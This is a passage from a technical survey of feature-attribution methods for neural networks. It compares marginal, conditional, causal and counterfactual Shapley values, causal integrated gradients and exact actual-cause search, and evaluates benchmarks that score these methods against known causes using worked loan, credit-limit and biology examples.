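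These answers don't conflict, because one describes the effect of changing a number on the application form and the other the effect of changing a fact about the applicant. An engineer looking for a fault in the network needs the first. An applicant deciding whether to look for a better-paid job needs the second, which includes how the features affect one another in the world. An auditor may need both, since the output of a network that never uses an applicant's sex can still depend on sex through its effect on income.

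### Explaining the network or the world

Applicant F earns $1,000 a month more than average and spends $800 a month more, so F's limit is $1,600 above average. Shapley values divide this $1,600 between income and spending by averaging what each feature adds when it is added first and when it is added second. The split depends on the assumptions the calculation uses for a feature it has not yet added.

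Marginal Shapley values draw the missing feature from the whole population, regardless of the features already in place. Adding F's income first therefore leaves spending at its average, so income scores 0 and spending scores 1,600.

Conditional Shapley values draw each missing feature from people who resemble the applicant in the features already included. People with F's income spend $500 more than average, which puts their limits $1,000 above average. If income comes first, it adds $1,000 and spending adds $600. If spending comes first, it adds $1,600 and income adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, income contributes $500 and spending $1,100.

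Researchers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values when features depend on one another. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes the main positions. Dominik Janzing and colleagues defend marginal values as the causal explanation of an algorithm. They distinguish a real person's features from the numbers fed into the model. Setting one of those numbers does not change the others, so intervening on the model's inputs breaks any dependence between the features in the world. Kjersti Aas and colleagues argue that marginal values can mislead when features are strongly correlated, and recommend conditional values, which account for the dependence in the data. This avoids testing the model on unfamiliar combinations, such as a very low income with very high spending.

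Janzing's position is stronger for claims about the network, because it gives a score of 0 to a feature that the network does not use. Conditional values give income 500 although the network ignores it, and they would still do so if a raise had no effect on spending and a third factor, such as family wealth, drove both income and spending. They measure how much knowing F's income helps someone predict the limit, not the effect of either intervention.

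*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, published in July 2026, presents a taxonomy in which marginal and conditional calculations agree only when the features are independent. According to the taxonomy, most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and their scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, it says, and they hold even more rarely. Like the similar classification by Joshi and colleagues, this requirement suits claims such as "a raise would increase F's limit" but is too strict for claims about the network alone. The taxonomy itself describes the marginal calculation as a hard intervention.

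Many researchers call marginal Shapley values "interventional," which can mislead users into reading them as predictions about changes in people's lives.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues also use interventions, but they intervene on the features in the world. The value of a set of features S is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

the average output after an intervention has given the features in S their actual values and the others have responded.

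A feature's contribution to v has two parts. The direct part is the change in the average output when the feature takes its actual value and the features not yet added keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when those other features change in response. F's income has a direct part of 0 and an indirect part of 500, while the 1,100 for spending is all direct.

F's causal and conditional scores are the same only because income affects spending. The table shows F's scores, with income first, under four explanations of the same correlation.

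| Why income and spending are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Causal, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects spending | 0 / 1,600 | 500 / 1,100 | 500 / 1,100 | 1,000 / 600 |
| Spending affects income | 0 / 1,600 | 500 / 1,100 | 0 / 1,600 | 0 / 1,600 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 / 1,600 | 500 / 1,100 | 0 / 1,600 | 0 / 1,600 |
| Each affects the other | 0 / 1,600 | 500 / 1,100 | 500 / 1,100 | 500 / 1,100 |

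All four explanations can produce exactly the same records, so more data of the same kind will not show which row applies.

A causal Shapley value is not itself the effect of an intervention. F's extra income raises the limit by $1,000, but income's score is only half of that, because in one of the two orders spending is already fixed and income can no longer act through it. The asymmetric version in the last column, which adapts an idea of Christopher Frye and colleagues, uses only the orders in which causes come before their effects, so it gives income the full 1,000. The remaining 600 goes to spending, because F spends $300 more than is typical for F's income.

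The asymmetric version has a drawback, which Heskes and colleagues demonstrate with the XOR function. Suppose a network flags a form when exactly one of two boxes is ticked, and the boxes are independent and each ticked half the time. On a flagged form, each box scores 1/4. If an analyst then declares that the first box may affect the second, but with a strength of zero, the asymmetric scores change to 0 for the first box and 1/2 for the second, even though the network and the data are the same. The symmetric causal scores stay at 1/4.

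Heskes and colleagues illustrate the differences with a tree-based model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the weight on the season. Symmetric causal values put weight on both season and temperature, and they differed between the two days because 13°C is cool for October in Washington and warm for December.

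Heskes and colleagues prefer this last explanation because, according to psychological research, people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal in the circumstances. The research gives reason to expect that users will find the explanation natural, but they did not test this and call for studies with users. It gives no reason to reject the marginal values as a description of the model, which does rely mainly on temperature.

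### Counterfactual Shapley values

Causal Shapley values fill in missing features from the population, even when something is known about the individual case. In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) propose scores that keep the background of the case fixed. They start from the actual case and ask how the output would have differed if a set of features Z had taken the values found in another, randomly drawn case:

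effect(Z) = actual output − average output with Z replaced.

A feature's score is the average of effect(Z and the feature) − effect(Z) over all orders.

The relevant background fact about F is a habit of spending $300 more than is typical. F would keep this habit with an average income, so the limit would be $600 above average, and the effect of income is 1,600 − 600 = 1,000. Replacing spending, either alone or together with income, has an effect of 1,600. The scores are again 500 and 1,100 because the example is linear. These scores can differ from causal Shapley values when a feature's effect depends on the individual's background.

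Lee and colleagues set three requirements for an attribution:

- Causal admissibility: a feature scores 0 if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any case that fits the observations.
- Explanatory power: a feature has a non-zero score whenever some admissible method would give it one.
- Normality: of two causes with the same effect, the more unusual one scores higher. Lightning should get more credit for a forest fire than the oxygen in the air.

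They prove that their scores meet all three, but explanatory power only in a weak form that allows exceptions in a vanishingly small share of causal models.

Their experiments compare counterfactual scores with observational scores, as in the conditional method, and with interventional scores. One experiment uses images of coloured digits in which hue is correlated with the digit, except that every zero is white. A standard classifier learned from the colour images, and a greyscale classifier learned from greyscale copies, so it could not use hue. The observational scores were identical for the two classifiers. The interventional scores correctly gave hue a score of 0 for the greyscale classifier, but they also gave hue some credit for the standard classifier's labels on white zeros, where changing the hue has no visible effect. The counterfactual scores avoided this error because white ink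 is part of the background that the calculation keeps.

In another experiment, two classifiers judged from photographs whether a person's mouth was open. People who smile often have open mouths, so the researchers reweighted the training data for one classifier to remove this correlation. For a photograph of a smiling man with a closed mouth, both older kinds of score were positive for the smile in both classifiers. The counterfactual score was positive for the standard classifier and indistinguishable from 0 for the one trained on reweighted data. A test on 20 photographs of each combination of smiling or not smiling and open or closed mouth showed a similar pattern.

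The evidence from the faces is weaker than it looks, because Lee and colleagues judged the scores by what they expected from how they had trained each classifier. They did not check separately whether the reweighted classifier had stopped using smiles. The data also often determine only a range for a score, because nobody observes the same case both with and without a change. For the white zeros, this range included 0, which is consistent with no effect but does not establish it.

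### Causal Integrated Gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, October 2026) adapts integrated gradients, which handles thousands of features better than Shapley-based methods do. The adapted version splits each feature's change from the baseline to the input into a part that its causes explain and a remainder.

Let x1 be income and x2 spending, and let c(x1) be the typical spending at income x1. Then x2 = c(x1) + h, where h is the remainder. As α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the scores in the credit-limit example are

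income: ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x2 · c′(x1) · dx1/dα dα

spending: ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x2 · dh/dα dα.

With an average applicant as the baseline, F's income gets a score of 2 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 1,000 and F's spending gets 2 × 300 = 600. These scores equal the asymmetric causal Shapley values and add up to 1,600. In practice, an auxiliary model learns the function c from data, but the user has to supply the graph of which features affect which.

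The method gives nearly all the credit to the earliest causes. Suppose a model's output is x1 + x2, x2 is always an exact copy of x1, and both are 1. With a baseline of zeros, the Shapley methods and the new method divide the output of 2 as follows:

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | 1 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 |

Michiels and colleagues consider the last row's score of 0 for x2 correct, because x2 adds nothing beyond what x1 determines. But overwriting x2 with 0 lowers the model's output from 2 to 1, so the score is wrong for the network alone. They acknowledge this limitation, describing the method as "true to the data rather than to the model" and unsuitable for debugging.

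They tested the new method in three settings. In artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features and known equations, they compared each method's ranking of the features with the true effects of interventions. For features without causes of their own, the new method's ranking was almost perfect and that of causal Shapley values was close behind, while conditional values and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The new method took minutes, while causal Shapley values took hours. The model under study was a linear regression, so this test gives little evidence of how well the method works on a complicated network.

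The next test used simulated cells with more than 2,300 genes. A neural network predicted how far each cell had developed, and the task was to find the transcription factors (proteins that switch genes on or off) that drove the simulation. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, the new method scored about 98, higher than every other method tried. This kind of test favors methods that assign credit to upstream causes. But when cells in each of six developmental stages were analyzed separately, the new method ranked the right factors highly in all six, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation to Shapley values) in two, and integrated gradients in none. The graph alone cannot explain this success, because it was the same for every cell.

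The third test used real blood cells, some of which had been exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. No complete causal graph exists for the 6,941 genes in the test, so the researchers used a graph from a database of published findings. The new method ranked the transcription factors that respond to interferon higher than its rivals did, but its rivals were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. Those genes made up 64% of the new method's top 250 for dendritic cells, compared with 79% of DeepSHAP's. Which method a biologist should prefer therefore depends on whether they are looking for regulators or affected genes.

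### Exact causes when yes-or-no inputs are linked

All these methods return graded scores. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, by Strobel, Azeem and Leue (August 2026), instead finds every actual cause of an output, using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and a causal model of the inputs. Its main example is a network that estimates the risk that a borrower will default. The network has five yes-or-no inputs. Income and guarantor have no causes among the inputs, and the other three follow these equations:

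high expenses := high income XOR U1

negative cashflow := (high expenses AND NOT high income) XOR U2

unsecured exposure := (negative cashflow AND NOT guarantor) XOR U3

Each U stands for background factors. When it is 1, it reverses the result that the rest of the equation would give.

Applicant G has a high income, high expenses and a negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network's output is 0.66, and the bank classes anything from 0.5 as high risk. The algorithm looks for the causes of this classification in four steps:

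1. It picks a candidate cause, starting with single features, and sets it to the opposite of its actual value. It skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, so every cause it reports is minimal.
2. It marks every other feature as undecided. An undecided feature can later become natural, which means that it follows its equation, or a contingency, which means that it keeps its actual value.
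3. It calculates the range that each feature can take across these possibilities. For this it replaces logic with arithmetic that gives the same answers on 0 and 1: NOT a is 1 − a, a AND b is ab, a OR b is a + b − ab, and a XOR b is a + b − 2ab. It then passes the ranges through the network to get bounds on the output.
4. If the bounds lie entirely at or above 0.5, it rejects the candidate. If they lie entirely below 0.5, it has found a cause. If they include values on both sides, it splits the problem in two, with one undecided feature natural in one half and a contingency in the other, and returns to step 3 for each half.

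Computer scientists call this procedure branch and bound.

The algorithm identifies G's high expenses as a cause without splitting, because changing them to low reduces the output to 0.41. For income, the initial bounds run from 0.08 to 1.00. After the algorithm splits on cashflow and expenses, all four resulting cases are still high risk, so it rejects income as a cause. If G's cashflow were not negative, the third equation would turn unsecured exposure on, and G would still be high risk. But if unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, the same change reduces the output to below 0.5. Negative cashflow is therefore a cause, with unsecured exposure as the contingency.

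Links between inputs can change which features count as causes, as a second applicant, H, illustrates. H has a low income, high expenses, unsecured exposure and a guarantor, and the cashflow is not negative. The network classifies H as high risk too. If the inputs had no effect on one another, no single feature would be a cause, and the minimal causes would be the three possible pairs of income, expenses and exposure. With the equations that link the inputs, low income is a cause by itself, because raising H's income also changes H's expenses.

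This verdict assumes that H's expenses would be low if H had a high income, which nobody can check from H's application or from other bank records. The assumption follows from the first equation with U1 = 1, the only value consistent with H's high expenses and low income. But H may have a chronic illness that would keep expenses high at any income. Then raising H's income would leave H in the high-risk class, and low income would not be a cause by itself.

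Each feature can be part of the candidate, natural or a contingency, so n features allow up to 3^n combinations, or about 2.3 × 10^13 for 28 features. The algorithm took a median of 34.5 seconds with 28 features, the largest number for which it always finished within its 180-second limit. A program that checked the combinations one at a time failed beyond 20 features. The size of the network mattered little; with ten features, the algorithm took about as long for 8,160 hidden units as for 96. When Strobel and colleagues searched only for causes of at most eight features, almost all runs with up to 38 features finished in time, but 41% of the causes in the unrestricted tests had more than eight features.

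### The food-assistance case study

Strobel and colleagues also applied the algorithm to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. Officials reinvestigate a sample of households to find errors in benefit decisions. The researchers trained a network to predict which cases contain an error, so that officials could choose which to review.

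The network has 20 yes-or-no inputs. Ten describe the household directly, such as whether it has an elderly member. The other ten follow from these by federal regulation. For example, if "has an elderly member" is true, "has an elderly or disabled member" must also be true, so changing only the second to false would describe an impossible household.

The households that the network flagged in the test data had only 11 distinct profiles. With the regulation's equations in place, the algorithm found a median of 23 causes per profile. When Strobel and colleagues treated the inputs as independent, the median rose to 50. They then repeated the changes for all 1,118 causes found under independence, this time letting the ten derived features follow their equations. The network still flagged the household in 167 cases (14.9%). They call these causes spurious under their model.

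The test doesn't justify the word "spurious", because the Halpern–Pearl definition allows a contingency to hold derived features at their actual values and the test does not. The algorithm correctly reports G's negative cashflow as a cause, but this feature would also fail the test, because removing it changes the classification only if exposure stays fixed. The 14.9% is better understood as the share of reported changes that would not have worked for a household subject to the regulation. That is a serious flaw if the changes are offered as advice, but it doesn't show that the features did not contribute to the network's output.

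The paper presents the figure as evidence from one case study, not as a general estimate, and notes several limitations. Its equations leave out deductions, state waivers and special kinds of household. Some of the causes are derived features such as "eligible", which nobody can change except by changing something else. The network was also a weak predictor. It was right in 62.8% of test cases, while always giving the more common answer would have been right in 60.3%.

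### When the causal model of the inputs is wrong

A claim about the network alone needs no causal model of the inputs. The other methods need one, in increasing detail:

| Method | What the user must know about the inputs |
|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | A set of cases from which to draw replacement values |
| Conditional Shapley | How the features vary together |
| Causal Shapley | The same, plus a rough causal order, and whether the remaining correlations come from common causes or mutual influence |
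| Causal Integrated Gradients | Which features directly affect which, with no loops |
| Counterfactual Shapley | How this particular case would have responded to changes, or at least limits on the response |
| Exact search for actual causes | Every equation, and the background factors in this case |

The regulation supplied most of this knowledge for the food-assistance study, but no regulation sets out what causes what in applicants' lives. If a bank assumes that income affects spending when family wealth in fact drives both, causal Shapley values give F's income a score of 500, although a raise would not change F's limit. Because the two scores must add up to 1,600, spending's score falls to 1,100, which is also wrong. The direct part of a causal score therefore cannot safely replace a test of the network alone.

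Michiels and colleagues measured how much an incorrect graph worsened the search for driving transcription factors in their simulated cells. They altered some of the links among the genes that drive development and repeated the search. The score with the correct graph was 97.8.

| Change to the graph | 25% of links | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |
| True links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
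| True links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |

False links did little harm, probably because the auxiliary model has no relationship to learn and gives them almost no weight. Links in the wrong direction did much more harm. This suggests that a user who is confident about the direction of a possible link, but not about whether it exists, should include it. This may not hold when a common cause makes two features correlated, since the auxiliary model would then learn a relationship where no causal link exists.

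Leaving a cause out of the graph also makes the indirect scores less accurate. In a separate test on artificial data, removing one of a feature's two causes raised their median error from about 29% to between 74% and 79%.

Running the network again cannot reveal any of these mistakes, because overwriting an input only shows how the network responds, not how the applicant's circumstances would change. To find out whether a raise increases spending, someone has to study people whose incomes changed for reasons unrelated to their spending. Woodward's conditions on an intervention are much harder to meet in such a study than inside a network. Until that evidence exists, an analyst can report the network-only result separately and recalculate the causal scores under each plausible model of the inputs. For F, income's causal Shapley value would be either 0 or 500, depending on which of these models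 is used.

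## Scoring attribution methods against known causes

Comparing their formulas shows that attribution methods measure different things, but finding out how often a method's scores match the causes in an actual network requires experiments on networks whose causes are already known. For years, researchers mostly judged attribution maps by eye. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this practice encourages cherry-picking and lets viewers see what they expect to see. They cite an experiment in which many saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network.

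### The procedure

An evaluation has five steps:

1. Choose a network whose causes someone can establish. It needs either few enough features to run every configuration or weights simple enough to reason about.
2. Fix the intervention, including the replacement value for each feature.
3. Compute the truth under each standard. For the single-run standard, this means the actual causes in each run or their degrees of responsibility. For the all-configuration standard, it means the total causes or their influences.
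4. Turn the method's scores into a set of features or a ranking.
5. Measure how well the two agree, and compare the result with a control such as a random ranking.

The second step is easy to neglect. Applicant E's income scored +0.4 relative to an income of zero and −0.2 relative to the mean income. A researcher who compared the first score with the effect of substituting the mean would wrongly conclude that the method had reversed the sign.

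### Measures of agreement

For sets, the usual measures are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the selected features that are causes, and recall is the share of the causes that the method selected. The F1 score combines them as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In run B, the applicant has a guarantor, a low income and a poor record. Occlusion with a baseline of zeros scores these three features 1, 0 and 0. The exact Shapley values, which average over all eight configurations, are 11/24, −1/24 and −1/24. If we select every feature with a nonzero score, we get only the guarantor from occlusion, which is the only actual cause of B's approval. From the Shapley values we get all three features, which are all total causes.

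| Method | Selected | Standard | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Guarantor | Single-run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Guarantor | All-configuration | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Exact Shapley values | All three | Single-run | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Exact Shapley values | All three | All-configuration | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Occlusion passes the single-run standard and fails the other, while the Shapley values do the reverse. On a benchmark that used only one standard, one of these methods would get a perfect score and the other a poor one. The results also depend on the cut-off. If we ignored scores smaller than 0.05, only the guarantor would count as a cause under the Shapley values, so they would pass the single-run standard and fail the other.

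For rankings, a common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are n features and no ties, it equals

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a feature's rank in the truth and its rank by score. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order. Swapping the top two of four features gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Swapping the bottom two also gives 0.8, even if neither of them has much effect. In a network with thousands of inputs, the order of the many unimportant ones can dominate the result. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a lower correlation for language models when the comparison included every token, and suggests noise in the many small scores as the main reason.

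The AUROC avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cause scores higher than a randomly chosen non-cause, so random guessing gives 0.5. It does not depend on the order among the causes.

Sign agreement is the share of causes for which the score and the true effect have the same sign. It needs its own test, because a method can find the important features and still get their directions wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) recommends scoring importance and direction separately, after tests on internal features of a language model. Some benchmarks can't measure sign agreement because they discard the signs. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, takes the absolute value of every score before any comparison.

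### Scores compared with degrees of responsibility

Most research on causation concerns general causes, and *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) notes that identifying actual causes has received little attention. One exception is *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* by Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), which uses the degree of responsibility as the ground truth for a benchmark. The degree of responsibility measures how close a feature came to being decisive.

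They generated random logical formulae with 3 to 10 variables, ten for each size. One family used only AND and OR, and the other also used NOT and XOR. For each formula they trained a network with 12 inputs until it was always right. Inputs not in the formula were irrelevant. They then compared each method's scores with the true responsibilities for all 4,096 combinations of input values.

In general, computing responsibility required a search through the whole truth table. For formulae that mention each variable only once, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues found a method that takes two quick passes. The loan rule, "guarantor OR (income AND record)", is such a formula, and run A shows how the method works:

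- The first pass goes from the variables up to the output and counts the changes needed to reverse each part. Reversing "income AND record" takes one change. Reversing the whole formula takes two, since both routes to approval have to fail.
- The second pass goes back down and counts how many other changes each variable needs before it becomes decisive. The guarantor needs one change on the other side of the OR. Income and record each need one as well, the removal of the guarantor. All three responsibilities are therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

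To compare graded scores, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This treats each list as shares that add up to 1. If p is the list of true shares, q the list from the method, and m the average of the two, the divergence is

½ Σ p_i ln(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i ln(q_i/m_i).

It is 0 for identical lists. Shares cannot be negative, so the measure does not test signs. These are the average divergences for the smallest and largest formulae:

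| Method | AND/OR, 3 variables | AND/OR, 10 variables | With NOT/XOR, 3 variables | With NOT/XOR, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Gradient | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
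| Gradient times input | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

B-ReX, the researchers' own method, divides the inputs into groups, masks combinations of groups to see how few others must change before a group becomes decisive, and repeats this within each group that matters. It ranks first in every column, as expected, because it was designed to estimate the same quantity that is used as the ground truth.

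Part of the other methods' divergence from the true shares arises because they estimate a different quantity. In run A the true shares are 1/3 each, while integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline both give 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The divergence is 0.057 even though both calculations are correct. If we take the influences as the truth instead, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the divergence falls to 0.002.

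Changing which features count as relevant can also change which method scores best. A 2020 benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues counted a value as relevant only if it was decisive for its own part of the formula. Neither value is decisive in "true OR true", but Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both matter. When Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a formula that joins two XORs with an AND, the gradient identified exactly the right features in 77% of cases, DeepLIFT in 73% and B-ReX in 64%.

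Responsibility and the older measure of relevance both concern single runs. The truth tables also contain each variable's influence, so comparing the methods with the all-configuration standard would have taken almost no extra work. Judging from run A, that comparison might have changed the ranking of the methods considerably.

### Networks with hand-set weights

A network that is right on all 4,096 inputs must have the same total causes as the formula it learned. No training set for images is that complete, so a network can be perfectly accurate while ignoring features its designers meant it to use. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on artificial images with relevant objects in the centre and near the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training data using only the objects near the edge. A benchmark that treated the central objects as causes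 would have marked a correct attribution as wrong.

Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to several earlier benchmarks. One of these, from *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021), alters datasets so that the right attribution should be known. Zhang and colleagues instead skip training and set every weight by hand.

Their main network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. It first has to recognise a colour, which it does with ReLU units. For whole numbers x and i, the expression

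ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the version for i = N from the version for i = N − 1 gives a unit that is 1 only when x is exactly N. A pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds the three detectors, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU, which leaves 1 only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. The result has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small standard image classifier.

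Each image contains coloured patches on a uniform background, and the true causes are the pixels in the patches. Pixels of the target colour contribute positively, and pixels of the competing colours negatively. Since attribution maps are graded, Zhang and colleagues use soft versions of precision and recall. If a_j is a pixel's score and g_j its true value,

precision = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|a_j| and recall = Σ|a_j g_j| / Σ|g_j|.

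A method passes if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | Passes if signs are ignored; fails on positive and negative contributions taken separately |
| LIME | Passes with two of three programs for dividing the image into regions; fails with the third |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Pass with the background colour as baseline; fail with black |
| GradCAM, IBA, ExPerturb | Pass on positive contributions, the only kind they are built to find |

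The background colour was (20, 20, 20), a near-black grey, and using (0, 0, 0) instead made two methods fail. Zhang and colleagues describe black as an incorrect baseline. It is incorrect for this benchmark because the ground truth is defined by comparing a pixel's own colour with the background colour. Under the all-configuration standard, every pixel in the image is a total cause, because painting any background pixel in the target colour would raise the count. The benchmark therefore tests a version of the single-run standard with one fixed replacement value.

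### The geoscience benchmark

An older benchmark takes a different approach to the truth. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, invented a climate in which the correct attribution follows from the equation. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points, and calculated a regional climate variable from each map as

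F(X) = C_1(X_1) + C_2(X_2) + … + C_458(X_458).

Each C_i is a bent line that passes through zero, so the contribution of grid point i is C_i(X_i). A trained network explained just over 99% of the variance in new samples, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

Mamalakis and colleagues then correlated each method's map with the true contributions over 100,000 test samples:

| Method | Average correlation |
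|---|---|
| Gradient, smoothed gradient | About 0 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | About 0.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, common rule | About 0.8 |

Another rule for relevance propagation, which uses only positive contributions inside the network, gave every grid point the same sign as the prediction. In one sample, it marked the whole Atlantic as a positive influence when the true influence was negative.

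Mamalakis and colleagues point out that sensitivity, which the gradient measures, differs from the contributions used as the truth here. The gradient's score of zero therefore does not make it a bad method.

Occlusion's correlation of 0.8 is more puzzling. Occlusion with a zero baseline gives the exact effect on the network's output of replacing a value with zero, so the correlation would have been 1 if the network had learned the equation perfectly. The shortfall must come from the network, despite its 99% accuracy. Neighbouring sea temperatures rise and fall together, so the network could probably rely on one grid point in place of its neighbour with little loss of accuracy. The benchmark specifies the causes in the equation but only approximates those in the network, which is the weakness Zhang and colleagues wanted to remove.

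A sum also leaves out the hardest cases. Replacing one temperature with zero has the same effect whatever the other temperatures are, so the two standards always give the same answer and overdetermination cannot occur. Integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values would all be exactly right for such an equation, so they agree here, although they disagree about run A of the loan network.

### Removing every connection in a trained network

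With enough computing power, a researcher can establish the true causal effects in a trained network by carrying out every single intervention. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) does this for a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model's wiring follows an anatomical map of the fly's brain, and training set the remaining parameters. The study scores 604 connections between cell types rather than input features, but the procedure and the problem of choosing a replacement are the same.

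Dhawan used ten trained models and two behaviours. The first is the response to a moving striped pattern, and the second is the tendency to see motion in reverse when the pattern's light and dark stripes keep swapping. If M is the strength of the behaviour, the effect of connection j is

(M − M without j) / M.

"Without" here can mean that the current through the connection is set to zero, to its average during other films (the held-out mean), or to its value during the film for the other behaviour (the counterfactual). Dhawan compared these effects with scores from integrated gradients and from edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a replacement from the slope at the model's normal state. Both kinds of score can be constructed for any of the three interventions.

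| Method | Score built for | True effects from | Spearman, behaviour 1 | Spearman, behaviour 2 | AUROC | Share of top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
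| | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |
| Patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
| | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |

Scores built for one intervention barely predict how effects rank under another. Noise among the tiny effects does not explain this, because the gap remained when Dhawan looked only at connections with large true effects. For patching with the held-out mean, the correlation was then 0.13 for the mismatched score and 0.78 for the matched one. Dhawan concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention the score was built for. Matched scores can also do poorly, as integrated gradients reached only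 0.118 for the second behaviour under the counterfactual replacement. However, that behaviour was very weak in six of the ten models, which makes its effects hard to measure.

The last two columns hardly depend on the match. The AUROC is above 0.9 in every row, so a mismatched score can still be used to shortlist important connections. The shortlist will be incomplete, since even the best method found only about 13 of the true top 20, though a random choice would usually find one or none.

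Even perfect knowledge of single effects has limits. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and checked whether the model still detected the direction of motion in most of the test films. When connections were ranked by their true single effects, the model needed a median of 320 to do so. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) addressed a similar concern by removing parts of a small game-playing network both singly and in combination, because functions often arise from groups of interacting parts. A benchmark built on single removals cannot test whether a method finds such groups.

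### Deletion and insertion curves

Most researchers who propose an attribution method test it on networks where nobody knows what causes the output. They usually rely on a deletion curve. They start from the actual input, replace features with their baseline values one at a time, highest score first, and plot the output. A steep early fall counts in the method's favour. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a steep early rise is better.

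For run A, with a baseline of zeros, three possible rankings give these outputs:

| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor, income, record | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Income, guarantor, record | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Income, record, guarantor | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The first and second rankings have the same deletion curve, and the second and third have the same insertion curve. A ranking scores well on deletion if removing its top features quickly breaks every route to approval, and on insertion if adding them quickly completes a single route.

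Each curve tests only four of the eight configurations, because every step keeps the changes made before it. With twenty features, it tests 21 configurations out of more than a million. The curve therefore doesn't show the effect of changing a low-ranked feature first. The curves also depend only on inputs and outputs, so they are the same for the two loan networks that make identical decisions through different internal steps, even though the actual causes of A's approval differ between them.

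Methods that disagree can therefore do equally well. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes. Altering the highest-scoring location changed the network's next decision about half the time. The three methods' averages over six networks differed by at most 0.02 on this measure, even though the methods highlighted different kinds of information. Mamalakis and colleagues add that deletion only compares methods with one another, so the steepest curve in a study may still fall much more slowly than the best possible one.

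Half-deleted inputs are also unlike the training data, which was the problem in the flatworm example. To measure how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues gave their hand-built network extra units that disturb the count whenever an unfamiliar colour appears. These units imitate a trained network's erratic behaviour on strange inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by each test and correlated each ranking with the one based on the known causes.

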